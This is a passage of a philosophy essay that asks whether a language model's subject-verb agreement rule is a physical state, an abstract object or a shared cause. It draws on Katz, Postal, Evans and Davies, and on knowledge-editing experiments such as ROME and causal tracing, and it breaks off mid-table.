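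The alternative is to pick out some of the weights. In the LSTM, the obvious candidates are the connections of units 776, 988 and 1150. But each unit in that layer has 5,200 incoming weights, and the units at the other end of those connections also serve other purposes. For example, the numbers that mark "boys" as plural at the input belong to a list that the network also uses to predict what boys are likely to do. One could count only the weights that disrupt agreement when changed. This is sensible, but it selects weights by what they do, and there may be no other physical difference between them and the rest.

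This may suggest that the rule is a disposition, which the weights explain. Philosophers usually describe a disposition by a stimulus and a manifestation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Solubility, for instance, is a disposition to dissolve in water. An object can have a disposition without ever showing it. An older entry in the same encyclopedia gives the example of a vase whose owner hopes it will never shatter. The agreement rule would be a disposition to favour a plural verb whenever the subject is plural. An idle network can have such a disposition, and a researcher can describe it without dividing up the weights.

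The weights already determine whether a network has the disposition, so the disposition adds no further physical ingredient. It groups networks by what they would do, whatever their weights. Block's machine therefore belongs in the same group as pythia-1b, because it would also favour a plural verb after every plural subject in its table. A physicalist could exclude the machine by requiring the disposition to have the right kind of basis, but then the basis would be what distinguishes having the rule from conforming to it.

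Some philosophers think that a disposition is epiphenomenal, meaning that its physical basis causes all the effects and the disposition itself causes nothing. *Cognitive Abilities as Macroscopic Dispositional Properties* finds a partial consensus behind the dispute over this, since the dispositions in question are reducible in principle to a microscopic basis. But if only the basis causes anything, a rule that is a disposition has no effect on the verb, which contradicts the first premise of the argument.

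### Exchanging two units

A small example shows how hard it is to say which physical state matters. Imagine a network in which two hidden units, with activations $h_1$ and $h_2$, feed an output that serves as the score for "are":

$$y = 2h_1 + 3h_2$$

Suppose the activations for "The keys to the cabinet" are (1, 0), so the score is 2. If we swap the two units, along with all the weights into and out of them, the same input gives the activations (0, 1). The output weights have swapped too, so the score is $3 \cdot 0 + 2 \cdot 1$, which is still 2.

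The same is true for every input and for layers of any size. Let $W$ stand for the weights into a layer, $v$ for the weights out of it, and $\sigma$ for the function that each unit applies to its own sum. A matrix $P$ that only reorders the units gives

$$(Pv)^{\top}\sigma(PWx) = v^{\top}P^{\top}P\,\sigma(Wx) = v^{\top}\sigma(Wx)$$

The first step works because each unit applies $\sigma$ separately, so the units can be reordered before or after it. The second works because $P^{\top}P$ puts the units back in their original order. The units of an LSTM can be reordered in the same way if their gates and the connections between them are reordered too. The second layer of the network that Lakretz and colleagues studied has 650 units, and the number of ways to order them has 1,548 digits. In most of these orders, setting unit 776 to zero would test something unrelated to plural subjects.

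If the rule is an ordered list of activations or weights, exchanging the units changes the rule. It also changes the physical state, because the computer now stores the numbers in different places. Yet it seems wrong to say the rule has changed, just as it would be wrong to say that a choir sings a different piece when two singers change places. Identical outputs can't be the only reason, since Quine's two grammars also agreed on every sentence. But those grammars divided sentences differently, whereas the exchange leaves every connection between units as it was. A physicalist can reply that only the connections matter, not the positions. That is plausible, but it identifies the rule with an arrangement that many different physical states could share.

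Copying the file that contains the model's weights raises another problem for this view. If the rule were one particular state of one particular machine, the copy would have a different rule, and deleting the original file would destroy the original rule. Most people would say that both copies have the same rule, even though they could be physically very different, with one held as electric charge in a memory chip and the other as magnetised spots on a disk. The relevant state also can't be the stored weights alone, because a file on a disk doesn't produce verbs until a computer loads it and runs the procedure for using the weights.

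Engineers often save memory by storing a model's weights at lower precision, which means rounding them. Suppose the output weights in the example were 2.04 and 2.97. Rounding them to whole numbers changes the score for "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" from 2.04 to 2. The network would choose a different verb only if the score for "is" lay between those two values. Rounding to the nearest five instead makes the weights 0 and 5, and the score falls to 0. If the rule were the exact setting of the weights, even rounding to whole numbers would replace it with a different rule. If the rule is a range of settings, that range must have limits, and we can find them only by checking which verbs the network chooses at different settings.

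### Physical instances of a kind that isn't physical

The physicalist's best reply is to distinguish types from tokens. Each time a network has the agreement rule, its having the rule is a physical state of a particular machine at a particular time, and that state causes the verb it produces. These instances need not share any physical property that other states lack. The original network and its copy are then two instances of having the same rule, and so are the networks before and after the exchange of units. The causal argument still holds, because it concerns only particular causes and their effects.

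Quine took this position about the mind, writing that "a mental state is a state of nerves", whether or not anyone understands the mechanism. Yet Verhaegh explains that Quine did not expect to find one mechanism that is present when, and only when, a person is thinking about Vienna. Every such thought is some bodily state, but these states belong together because they are thoughts about Vienna. Quine borrowed the philosopher Daniel Dennett's terms for this combination, "token physicalism" and "type dualism". He also accepted that many regularities in psychology concern what a movement achieves. For example, a rat that has learned a maze runs it correctly, whichever muscles it uses.

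Quine compared mental states to diseases, which doctors often recognise by their symptoms before anyone knows the cause. He noted that some supposed diseases, such as the vapours, turned out to have no uniform cause and not to be diseases at all. A physicalist who says that many different states are all instances of having the agreement rule therefore has to explain what unites them besides the verbs they produce. The LSTM has one unit for singular subjects and another for plural ones, while pythia-1b relies mainly on an attention head and two groups of neurons. If both networks have the rule, they must share something about how their parts work together, which a list of the parts would leave out.

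## The view that a rule is an abstract object

The LSTM and pythia-1b choose verbs by different mechanisms, so it is not obvious what physical state they share. A Platonist does not need to identify one to say that they share the rule. On this view, "plural subjects take plural verbs" is a single abstract object, and it is no more inside either network than the number 12 is inside a calculator that displays it.

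Jerrold Katz set out linguistic Platonism in *Language and Other Abstract Objects* (1981) and defended it with Paul Postal in *Realism vs. Conceptualism in Linguistics* (1991). The philosopher Scott Soames argued for a related position in 1984. For Katz, linguists discover the structure of sentences by intuition and reason, much as mathematicians discover facts about numbers. In *The Metaphysics Market* (1991), Botha repeats Katz and Postal's example sentence, "Flying planes can be dangerous". The sentence cannot occur on Christmas Day, be in Bethlehem or shatter crystal, although an utterance of it at a high enough pitch could shatter crystal.

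Katz distinguished abstract objects from scientific idealisations. Physicists use a frictionless plane as a simplified stand-in to describe real surfaces. Katz held that a sentence is not a simplified utterance, because statements about a sentence are about that sentence alone.

The view depends on separating a language from people's knowledge of it. Oya Márquez (2016), in *The Platonist View About the Subject Matter of Linguistics*, explains that Katz and Soames compared linguistics to number theory, which studies numbers rather than how people do sums. Soames noted that two people can speak the same language even if one understands sentences faster or makes fewer mistakes, so facts about speed and error are not facts about the language. Platonists don't deny that speakers have knowledge in their heads, or that psychologists should study it. Katz thought psychologists could use grammars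 to explain how people speak, as engineers use mathematics.

### Sentences as types

One argument for Platonism starts from the difference between types and tokens:

1. When linguists describe a sentence, they describe a type.
2. Types are not in space and time.
3. So what linguists describe is not in space and time.

Katz and Postal supported the first premise by imagining linguists in New York and San Francisco who discuss the two meanings of "Flying planes can be dangerous". If each were describing an inscription in a particular brain, they would have no common subject. Postal (2009), in *The Incoherence of Chomsky's 'Biolinguistic' Ontology*, supports the second by asking where the French sentence "Ça signifie quoi?" is, since it could hardly be in France, in the French consulate in New York or in President Sarkozy's brain.

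Pullum and Scholz (1997), in *Theoretical Linguistics and the Ontology of Linguistic Structure*, reply that statements about types may be shorthand for statements about classes of similar tokens. Someone who says that the polar bear eats seals does not believe in an extra bear besides the ones in the Arctic. They do not endorse this account of sentences, but they think the argument fails unless Platonists can rule it out. Postal would object that a class is itself abstract, since one can weigh two pencils but not the set of them. The shorthand must therefore stand for statements about tokens alone. This is easy for "this sentence has two meanings", which becomes "people could take any utterance of it in two ways". It is harder for a sentence that nobody will ever utter, because there are no tokens to mention.

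The second premise is also open to doubt. Postal compares sentences to Sibelius's Fifth Symphony, which he thinks has no location. Stainton puts Beethoven's Fifth in a different category, along with the U.S. Constitution and the 2009 Ford Focus (the model, not any one car). None of these is a particular physical object, but they all depend on people, and we have to investigate the world to learn about them. He calls such things "abstractish". If sentence types are like the Ford Focus, the argument shows only that a sentence is not the same thing as any one utterance of it.

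### Infinitely many sentences

English seems to have no longest sentence. Anyone can turn "I know that I exist" into "I know that I know that I exist", and no repetition is obviously the last one that English allows. Postal uses this against Chomsky, who held both that a language is a state of the brain and that it is infinite:

1. English has infinitely many sentences.
2. A brain is finite, and so is everything it ever produces.
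3. So English is neither a state of a brain nor a collection of things that brains produce.

If there are infinitely many sentences, they can be paired one to one with 1, 2, 3 and so on, but a brain doesn't contain infinitely many of anything. The same argument applies to a network. Some of Chomsky's supporters told Postal that a brain *would* produce infinitely many sentences if it had unlimited time and memory. Postal doesn't accept this as an idealisation, because physicists who ignore friction leave something out, whereas this proposal adds infinitely many sentences that, on the biological view, could never exist.

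According to *Linguistics, Psychology, and the Ontology of Language*, the same argument would make psychology a branch of mathematics, because there is also no limit to the thoughts a person could in principle have. The argument wrongly treats a claim about what could exist as a claim about what does exist.

A network makes the distinction concrete. Suppose it has a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces and can take in 2,000 of them at a time. The number of different full-length texts it could receive is

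$$50{,}000^{2{,}000} \approx 10^{9{,}398}$$

The weights determine the probability of "are" after each of these texts, although the network will only ever process a tiny fraction of them. This makes sense without supposing that the unprocessed texts exist somewhere. But the number of texts is finite, and the existence of infinitely many English sentences does not help to say which rule the network follows beyond its limit.

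The first premise, that English is infinite, may be a consequence of Platonism rather than evidence for it. Nefdt reports a later argument by Pullum and Scholz that the axioms of arithmetic guarantee that every number has a next one, but nothing comparable guarantees that every sentence has a longer one. People's ability to keep producing new sentences does not require infinity either. A haiku has at most 17 syllables, yet there are around $10^{34}$ possible haiku in Japanese, enough for poets to go on indefinitely without repeating one by accident. Nefdt adds that if a grammar only models something messy in the physical world, adding one more "very" might at some point make a phrase ungrammatical. If the grammar defines an abstract object, that cannot happen unless the rules set such a limit.

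Postal and the linguist Terence Langendoen went further and argued that some sentences are infinitely long. They began from the principle that, for any collection of sentences, there is a sentence that joins them all with "and". Some collections are infinite, they argued, and no data could justify restricting the principle to finite ones. Pullum and Scholz point out that some philosophers of mathematics believe only in finite collections and so would not need the restriction. The argument therefore works only for people who already accept infinite sets.

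### Truths that could not have been otherwise

If "John killed Bill" is true, "Bill is dead" must be true as well, because of what the two sentences mean. Katz and Postal built a third argument on such cases:

1. It is necessary that "John killed Bill" entails "Bill is dead" in English.
2. Facts about brains are contingent, which means that they could have been different.
3. So the entailment is not a fact about brains.

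Katz also gave the example that genuine coin of the realm is not counterfeit. He argued that if this truth came from human psychology, it would show only that people cannot conceive of a genuine counterfeit coin. People once could not conceive of four-dimensional space either, but that did not make it impossible.

Pullum and Scholz answer that a sentence can exist contingently and still express a necessary truth. If sentences are inscriptions in brains, they might never have existed, because there might have been no brains. But a sentence could still be necessary in the sense that it cannot exist without being true.

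The philosopher Alvin Plantinga had objected that this kind of definition seems to turn a contingent truth into a necessary one. If a sentence has to be a brain inscription, then "There are brain inscriptions" is true whenever it exists. Pullum and Scholz reply that a sentence can describe a situation in which it would not exist. "I do not exist" is true of a world without the speaker, although the speaker could not say it there. In the same way, "There are brain inscriptions" is false of a world without brains, so it is contingent. The reply seems sound, and it means that we cannot infer what sentences are made of from whether what they express is necessary.

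The agreement rule is a less promising example for Katz and Postal, because it does not look necessary. English speakers could have used one verb form for every subject, as they already do with most verbs in the past tense ("the key fell", "the keys fell"). A Platonist can say that those people would have spoken a different language, and that the language we call English could not lack its rules any more than a triangle could lack a side. This fits Katz's description of a language as a "timeless, unchangeable, objective structure", which Botha quotes, but it fits less well with Soames's list of the questions that guide linguistics, which includes how a language has changed. If languages are timeless, the history of English has to be the history of people moving from one language to another.

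If a rule is an abstract object, then Pythia-1b's training changed which grammar the network fitted as it learned agreement, but did not change any grammar itself. Which grammar the network fits is as contingent as any other fact about a machine.

### One kind of thing or several

Katz and Postal also argued by elimination. They reasoned that linguistic objects must be physical, mental or abstract, and that they must be abstract because the other two answers fail. Pullum and Scholz object that there are more than three answers. Sentences could be abstract but made by minds, or they could be useful fictions. A single theory could also describe objects of several kinds, or the same statements could be true of several kinds of object at once. Katz and Postal said in a footnote that every other position they knew of reduced to one of their three, but they did not show how. So even if their objections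 to the psychological view were sound, Katz and Postal would not have shown that *all* linguistic objects are abstract.

Some linguistic objects seem not to be abstract. Linguists define a nasal sound by the position of a body part, the velum, which is the soft part at the back of the palate. Some statements about language seem to be about both abstract and concrete things. The rule that an English preposition comes before its noun phrase holds for printed text and for abstract sentence structures that nobody will ever utter. Pullum and Scholz searched *Wall Street Journal* text from 1987 to 1989 and found many sequences like "at the White House" but none like "the White House at". On the view they call pluralism, neither the structures nor the printed text is the rule's one true subject. The agreement rule could likewise hold for abstract sentences, books and the text that pythia-1b produces.

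Stainton is a different kind of pluralist. He thinks a language is a single hybrid with physical, mental, abstract and social sides. Part of his case for the social side is that we say a five-year-old is still learning English, not that the child has already mastered a private language. Carlos Santana has also defended pluralism about language. Postal objects that the categories in such a hybrid exclude one another, since nothing can be both inside and outside the mind, or both have a location and lack one.

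Stainton replies that the contradiction disappears if we use the terms in the right senses. Weeds are physical in the everyday sense, but they also depend on minds, because a plant is a weed partly because it tends to grow where people don't want it. Words can likewise be both physical and mind-dependent, and they are abstract only in the sense of being "abstractish". This makes the position consistent but offers little support for Platonism, because abstractish things depend on people, unlike Katz's sentences. Pullum and Scholz's pluralism allows for fully abstract objects alongside everything else a grammar is about.

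### How something without effects could be learned or explain anything

Abstract objects cause nothing, so nobody can see or hear them, and it is hard to understand how anyone could know about them. Katz agreed that intuition could not work like perception. Following Kant, he proposed that people construct mental representations of sentences from partly inborn knowledge of grammar. A faculty of intuition, guided by an inborn idea of an abstract object, then corrects the representations where they misdescribe the language.

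Botha collects several objections to this theory. The linguist Esa Itkonen complained that Katz had not explained why people's inner representations match the abstract objects so well. Philip Carr asked where the inborn idea came from, given that abstract objects could not have influenced evolution. Katz said he wanted only to explain how such knowledge is possible, not to provide a model of intuition. But the match between the representations and the objects is what needs explaining, so the theory seems incomplete even by this standard.

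Researchers have a complete record of what caused a network to learn a rule. Pythia-1b learned grammatical agreement because a training procedure adjusted its weights in response to text, and every adjustment follows from the text and the procedure. A Platonist could say that people who knew English wrote much of the text, and that the network acquired the rule through them. This is reasonable, but it doesn't explain how those people came to know an abstract object.

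It is also unclear how an abstract rule could explain why a network writes "are". A calculator displays 12 after someone enters 7 + 5 because of how its circuits work. The fact that 7 + 5 = 12 explains why the answer is right, but only someone who knows that the circuits add can use arithmetic to predict the display. Similarly, the agreement rule explains why "are" is correct after "The keys to the cabinet", but it predicts the network's choice only if the network has the rule. Platonists can therefore give abstract rules a role in explanation if they can also say what it takes for a network to have one.

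### The relation between a network and its rule

For a Platonist, the agreement rule could be a simple function from the number of the subject to the form of the verb:

$$R(\text{singular}) = \text{is}, \qquad R(\text{plural}) = \text{are}$$

If this function exists whether or not anyone builds a network, so do the function that always gives "is" and the one that makes an exception for "walruses". The existence of these functions therefore cannot explain why pythia-1b has the first rule and not the others. The network must be related to the first function in a way that it isn't related to the others, and an account of what it means to have a rule must explain that relation.

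A network whose outputs match the function conforms to the rule, but this isn't enough for the network to possess it. Block's lookup machine also conforms, and matching outputs can't distinguish between rules that give the same output for every input.

Postal suggests that a physical structure can at best *encode* rules, which requires someone to interpret it as representing them. If any interpretation will do, almost any network encodes almost any rule. Platonists therefore need to limit the acceptable interpretations, for instance by requiring that the network's internal causes correspond to the steps of the rule, which is roughly what computer scientists mean by implementing it. Katz and Postal had no settled account of how physical structures relate to rules, and wrote in a 1989 paper that Botha quotes that it was "hard at present to say what this relation consists in".

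Platonism about languages therefore leaves open what it is to possess a rule. Postal (2012), in *Chomsky's Foundational Admission*, approves of the philosopher Alexander George's remark that languages are not in the physical world, but the brain states that count as knowing them are. A Platonist can agree with the physicalist that having a rule is a physical state, or hold that having one is a pattern of causes that different machines could share.

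In his best-known example, Soames imagined a Martian with a radically different brain who spoke as we do and made all the same judgments about sentences. He concluded that the Martian would speak English. If he is right, researchers don't need to examine a network's internals to find out which language it produces. They may still need to examine them to find out whether the network has one rule for plural subjects or thousands of separate habits.

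### Why reuse is not evidence for abstract objects

Suppose a single direction in a network's activations marks "keys", "dogs" and "children" as plural. This feature is abstract in Locke's sense, but that does not make it an abstract object. Pullum and Scholz's suggestion about sentence types also works here, because "the plural direction" can be shorthand for all the physical states that resemble one another in marking a word as plural along that direction.

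There is a more general reason why the inference fails. Let $A$ be the claim that abstract objects exist and $E$ the finding that the network reuses the feature. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(\text{not } A \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid \text{not } A)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)}$$

If abstract objects cause nothing, they do not affect the network, so $E$ is equally probable whether or not they exist. The first fraction on the right is then 1, and the finding does not change the odds. Finding that the network used a separate mechanism for every noun would not change them either. Postal accepts a similar point about people, writing that on a Platonist view "no brain discovery can falsify any properly linguistic claims".

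*Linguistics, Psychology, and the Ontology of Language* describes a possible "psycho-platonist", who takes languages to be abstract but uses psychological evidence to work out their structure. It cites an experiment by Fodor, Bever and Garrett in which people heard a click during a sentence and had to say where it came. They were more accurate when the click came at the main boundary between phrases, which suggests that they divided sentences into phrases as they listened. A psycho-platonist could likewise treat the reuse of a feature as evidence about which grammar a network has learned, but that reuse would not be evidence that grammars are abstract objects.

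Physicists use real numbers to describe physical phenomena without claiming that the phenomena are made of numbers. Postal's remarks about physics suggest that interpretability researchers can likewise use a direction, which is a line in a space of 2,048 dimensions, to describe a machine's states without having discovered a mathematical object. Some philosophers think we should believe in numbers because scientists cannot do without them. If they are right, that reason doesn't depend on finding reuse, since researchers would also need numbers to describe a network that treated every noun separately.

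## The view that a rule is a shared cause

Many rules fit what pythia-1b writes, so a match with the agreement rule doesn't show that the network has it. In 1981 the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed that a speaker has a rule if one state inside the speaker helps to cause the right response in every case the rule covers, a view Martin Davies later developed. Evans explained the idea using a language with few enough sentences to list.

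### A language with a hundred sentences

The language has ten names (*a*, *b*, *c* and so on) and ten predicates (*F*, *G*, *H* and so on). A sentence consists of one predicate and one name, so there are 100 sentences. Suppose *a* stands for John and *b* for Harry, and *F* means "is bald" and *G* means "is happy". Then *Fa* means that John is bald.

Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, sets out two theories of this language. One has 100 axioms, each giving the meaning of a whole sentence. The other has 21. Ten assign a person or thing to each name, ten state what each predicate is true of, and the last combines them by stating that a sentence is true if and only if its predicate is true of whatever its name stands for. Working out what *Gb* means requires the axiom for *b* (Harry), the axiom for *G* (happy things) and the combining axiom.

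Both theories give every sentence the same truth conditions, the circumstances in which it would be true. A speaker who understands all 100 sentences therefore conforms to both, and we could not decide between the theories by asking what any sentence means.

Evans thought that a speaker's internal states could determine which theory is true of the speaker. The 21-axiom theory is true of a speaker who has twenty states, one for each word, if two of them explain the response to any given sentence. Each state helps to explain the responses to ten sentences. The list theory requires a hundred separate states, one for each sentence. Evans called these states dispositions in a "full-blooded" sense, meaning the underlying states that cause the behaviour, so two speakers could respond identically and still have different dispositions.

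Evans denied that these states were beliefs. A rat that has been sick after eating something will avoid that food, and its "belief" that the food is poisonous is nothing more than this avoidance. A person who believes the same thing can keep the food from children, take small doses to build up resistance, or serve it to an enemy. The state for *a* is more like the rat's, because it only helps the speaker understand sentences containing *a*. Someone who applies Evans's account to pythia-1b therefore doesn't have to credit the model with beliefs about grammar.

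### Changing one state

The two theories make different predictions about what happens when something alters a speaker's internal states.

| | List theory | 21-axiom theory |
|---|---|---|
| States expected in the speaker | 100 | 20 |
| Sentences affected by changing one state | 1 | 10 |
| Sentences affected by changing the states for both *a* and *F* | no such states | 19 |

The last figure is 10 + 10 − 1, because *Fa* contains both words.

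Evans couldn't open up a speaker and change a state, but he thought that learning and forgetting would provide similar evidence. Someone who has learned "John is bald", "John is happy" and "Harry is bald" may understand "Harry is happy" without ever having heard it. This is what we would expect if there is a state for each word, but the list theory gives no reason to expect it. An illness might also cause a speaker to lose all the sentences containing *a* at once. If the illness had instead destroyed ten of a hundred separate states at random, the chance that the ten lost sentences would all share a name or all share a predicate is

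$$\frac{20}{\binom{100}{10}} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-12}$$

The calculation assumes that the losses are independent. But a brain that stored the ten sentences about John next to one another could lose them all to one small injury, even if it had a separate state for each. A change of meaning would be better evidence of a shared cause than a loss would be. If altering one state made the speaker take all ten sentences to be about Harry, their closeness in the brain would not explain the change.

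The same test applies to subject-verb agreement. In the LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied, unit 776 and its connections are a shared cause for many sentences with plural subjects, much as the state for *a* is, and unit 988 does the same for singular subjects. So the single agreement rule in a grammar book may be closer to two axioms in this network, each with its own cause. The network still handled agreement in short sentences when either unit was removed, so these axioms apply only when it has to store the subject's number over a distance.

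This view answers Quine's question about what it would be for a speaker to have one of two equivalent grammars rather than the other. If one grammar treats AB as a unit and the other treats BC as a unit, which one the speaker has depends on whether a single state handles AB, or BC, wherever it occurs. That is a factual question, though it may be difficult to answer.

Peacocke (1986), in *Explanation in Computational Psychology*, placed descriptions of this kind at "level 1.5", between the first two of the three levels at which the vision scientist David Marr described a computing system. Level 1 specifies which function the system computes, level 2 the algorithm, and level 3 the hardware. Level 1.5 identifies the information the algorithm draws on. Speakers with the list and speakers with the 21 axioms are alike at level 1 but differ at level 1.5. Two speakers who both draw on the 21 axioms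 could still differ at level 2, if one looks up the name first and the other the predicate.

### The twenty-first axiom

Wright noticed that Evans required only 20 states for 21 axioms. Evans defined the state for a name *a* as one that leads a speaker who also understands a predicate to judge correctly the conditions under which a sentence combining the two is true. A speaker with all 20 states therefore already combines names with predicates correctly, so the axiom for combining them describes nothing further. But without that axiom, the theory implies nothing about whole sentences. Wright concluded that Evans had not explained what the axioms describe.

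A theorist can avoid the extra axiom by including the rule for combination in each predicate's axiom: "*F* with a name is true if and only if the thing named is bald." Ten such axioms and ten for the names are enough for all 100 sentences. But some speakers might have a separate mechanism for combining words, and disturbing it would affect all 100 sentences. The twenty-first axiom would then describe a real difference between speakers who otherwise behave alike. The late attention head in pythia-1b resembles such a mechanism, since it carries grammatical number to the verb for both singular and plural subjects.

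Wright also objected that Evans's definitions are circular. Evans defines understanding a name by what the speaker does with predicates already understood, and defines understanding a predicate in terms of names. The circularity matters less if an experimenter can change states directly. If changing a state affects all the sentences containing *a*, and no others, the experimenter can identify that state by its effects before anyone has defined understanding *F*.

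### The pattern for "coffee"

Davies turned Evans's idea into three conditions, which Budding applies to language models. First, the system's inputs and outputs must have meanings. Second, where several inputs and outputs share a pattern, one component must be a "causal common factor" behind all of them, which Davies called causal systematicity. Third, the inputs that the rule treats alike must share some physical property that triggers the common process. In the language Evans described, this property could be the sound of the name *a*, which is the same in all ten sentences.

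Davies thought many neural networks fail the last condition. They use distributed representations, in which many units together represent an item and each unit helps to represent many items. Smolensky had pointed out that such a network can represent "coffee" with one pattern in "drinking coffee" and a different pattern in "a cup of coffee". If the patterns have nothing in common, nothing guarantees that both will set off the same process. At best the patterns are similar, and the network only comes close to having a common cause.

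On Smolensky's picture, this is not a defect. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) calls the picture "Newtonian", presumably because Newton's mechanics is accurate only under certain conditions. On this picture, a grammar describes an idealised part of what the network does, but the network doesn't draw on the grammar, even tacitly, to produce its sentences. The article contrasts this with a "rogue" model, in which a second system, or a second aspect of the same system, embodies the grammar.

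Davies's verdict puts distributed networks in the same class as look-up tables, because neither has the required common factor. But a network that has learned agreement can handle nouns in combinations that were not in its training data, using the same weights each time, whereas Block's machine has a separate entry for every case. A criterion meant to exclude the machine shouldn't exclude the network for the same reason.

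One possible amendment is to ask whether many dispositions share a physical basis. A copper wire's dispositions to conduct heat and electricity do, because both depend on its mobile electrons. In a look-up table, each disposition has its own basis, so erasing one entry doesn't affect the others. In a distributed network, the weights that produce "are" after "keys" also help to produce it after "dogs". This test distinguishes the network from the table, but it may be too easy to pass, because everything the network has learned depends on the same set of weights. One would still have to find a part of the network that matters for subject-verb agreement in particular.

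### Is being nearby enough?

Budding replies to Davies by relaxing the last condition. Language models represent words with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers, so these words are close together in the space of activations. She argues that inputs needn't share an identical property if they are close enough for the network to detect the similarity and process them in the same way.

A transformer starts with identical patterns for the same word, which is stricter than requiring them to be close. Pythia-1b looks up "coffee" in its table and gets the same 2,048 numbers in both phrases. The patterns diverge only as later layers add information from the surrounding words. Smolensky's observation therefore applies to those layers, and the lookup meets Davies's original condition. This doesn't help much with agreement, because "keys" and "dogs" have different entries and the rule requires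 the network to treat them alike.

Closeness is also a doubtful substitute for a shared property, because it doesn't guarantee a shared cause. Take a network with one input $x$ and two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, 1 - x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x - 1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

The inputs 0.9 and 1.1 are close together, and both give the output 0.1. But only the first unit, $h_1$, is active for 0.9, and only the second is active for 1.1. Switching off $h_1$ changes the output for 0.9 to zero and has no effect on the output for 1.1. The input 0.1 is much further from 0.9 but depends on the same unit. Real networks, which have many more units, can also switch from one set of units to another between neighbouring inputs.

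Words can also be similar in many ways. "Keys" is closer in meaning to "key" than to "dogs", yet the agreement rule groups it with "dogs". The network must therefore respond to similarity in number and ignore other similarities. A common direction for plural nouns might supply the shared property that Davies wanted, but then the direction would be what mattered, and the words could still be far apart.

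Budding accepts that it is hard to confirm that similar inputs follow identical pathways. She therefore relies mainly on experiments in which researchers changed something inside a model and observed which outputs changed.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

The experiments come from Kevin Meng and colleagues, who in 2022 changed what language models output about particular facts. They began with causal tracing, in which the researcher gives the model a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", corrupts its activations until it no longer outputs "Paris", and then restores the original activations a few at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. MLP blocks in the middle layers were especially important.

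Meng and colleagues interpreted each block as a memory. As *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) explains, the block's first set of weights turns the stream at the last word of the subject, here "Tower", into a pattern called a key. Its second set, the matrix $W$, turns the key $k$ into a value $Wk$ that contains the associated fact. (These keys are different from the ones in attention.) To move the tower to Rome, the researcher finds a value $v_*$ that leads the model to write "Rome" and changes $W$ so that the tower's key, $k_*$, produces it. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, give the formula for this method, known as ROME:

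$$\hat{W} = W + (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ records how keys vary across ordinary text. Multiplying the new matrix by any key $k$ gives

$$\hat{W}k = Wk + s(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad s(k) = \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

For the tower's own key, $s$ is 1 and the output is exactly $v_*$. A key with $s = 0.9$ receives nine tenths of the change, and a key with $s = 0$ receives none. The edit therefore affects other sentences to the extent that their keys resemble the tower's, as measured by $s$. This resemblance is close to what Budding means by nearness.

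If the model has one common cause for the tower's location, changing that cause should change every sentence about the location and no others. Budding reports that the edits usually carried over to paraphrases and usually left unrelated facts unchanged. She concludes that the MLP blocks work as "a kind of causal common factor" but calls the evidence preliminary.

Some of the carrying over is less surprising than it sounds, because models of this kind process text from left to right and the stream at "Tower" depends only on the words up to that point. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of" therefore have the same key, and the edit changes the value at "Tower" in the same way in both. Here the model has the identical shared property that Davies asked for. But "The Eiffel Tower was designed by" also has that key, so the shared cause at this point concerns the tower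 in general, like Evans's state for *a*. The new value has to change the location without changing the designer. Paraphrases that put other words before the tower are a stronger test, because their keys can differ.

The formula also explains some failures. If the denominator is very small, the change to $W$ becomes very large. Benz and colleagues saw this when they edited GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, to place China in Antarctica. The size of the change was three orders of magnitude outside its normal range, and the model's perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, became about fifty times worse. Because the edit damaged the model's predictions so broadly, it can't identify the cause of one fact.

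Editing one fact has implications for others. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it is also in Italy and far from the Seine. Budding describes a model that was edited to put the tower in Berlin and then wrote that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way there, which goes well beyond paraphrasing the edited fact. But Benz and colleagues cite a study of these "ripple effects", by Roi Cohen and colleagues, among the work showing that ROME edits can be disruptive. When an edit does not change what the model outputs about an implied fact, the researcher may have missed the common cause, or there may never have been one. The model could have learned "The Eiffel Tower is in France" directly from text, without deriving it from the tower's being in Paris.

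### A successful edit and the original cause

An edit can carry over to every paraphrase and still reveal little about how the model worked before. A speaker of Evans's language who has a hundred separate states could be told, "From now on, whenever you hear *a*, think of Harry instead of John." Ten sentences would then change together, as the 21-axiom theory predicts, but only because the instruction added a common cause. ROME might also add a common cause to a model, since it writes a new value into the weights, chosen for its effect on the output.

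One of Benz and colleagues' cases fits this suspicion. They checked which words ranked highest in GPT2-XL's stream after each layer as it completed "Elon Musk was born in". In the original model, a word linked to South Africa first appeared among the top ten at layer 39, and "South" ranked first at layer 42. After an edit at layer 17 that made the birthplace Germany, "Germany" ranked first by layer 24. If the edit had only replaced one stored fact with another, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one. This is a single example, but it suggests that the model reaches the new answer by a different route.

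Other researchers tested whether edits work best at the place that causal tracing picks out. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, replicated Meng's results and found that edits in other places worked about as well. They point out that a successful edit doesn't show that the edited component was necessary for the change or the best one to choose. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, adapted methods for training models to behave as people want, and used them to find the best possible edit at any chosen place. The best edits at random places could work as well as retraining the whole model. They conclude that a successful edit provides "little to no evidence" that the edited place encodes the behaviour.

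More recent results are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models, LLaDA and Dream, that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, causal tracing predicted which layers were best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits also worked well in many layers where tracing found little. Two other ways of locating the facts agreed with tracing in both models, so the mismatch in Dream doesn't seem to be a fault of causal tracing. A model may normally recall a fact in some layers even though edits to other layers can easily override it.

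Causal tracing is better suited to Davies's question than editing is, because it restores activations that the model itself produced. But the layer it picks out can depend on the wording. Benz and colleagues tried three sentences about the Eiffel Tower on GPT2-XL:

| Sentence beginning | Layer picked out by causal tracing |
|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
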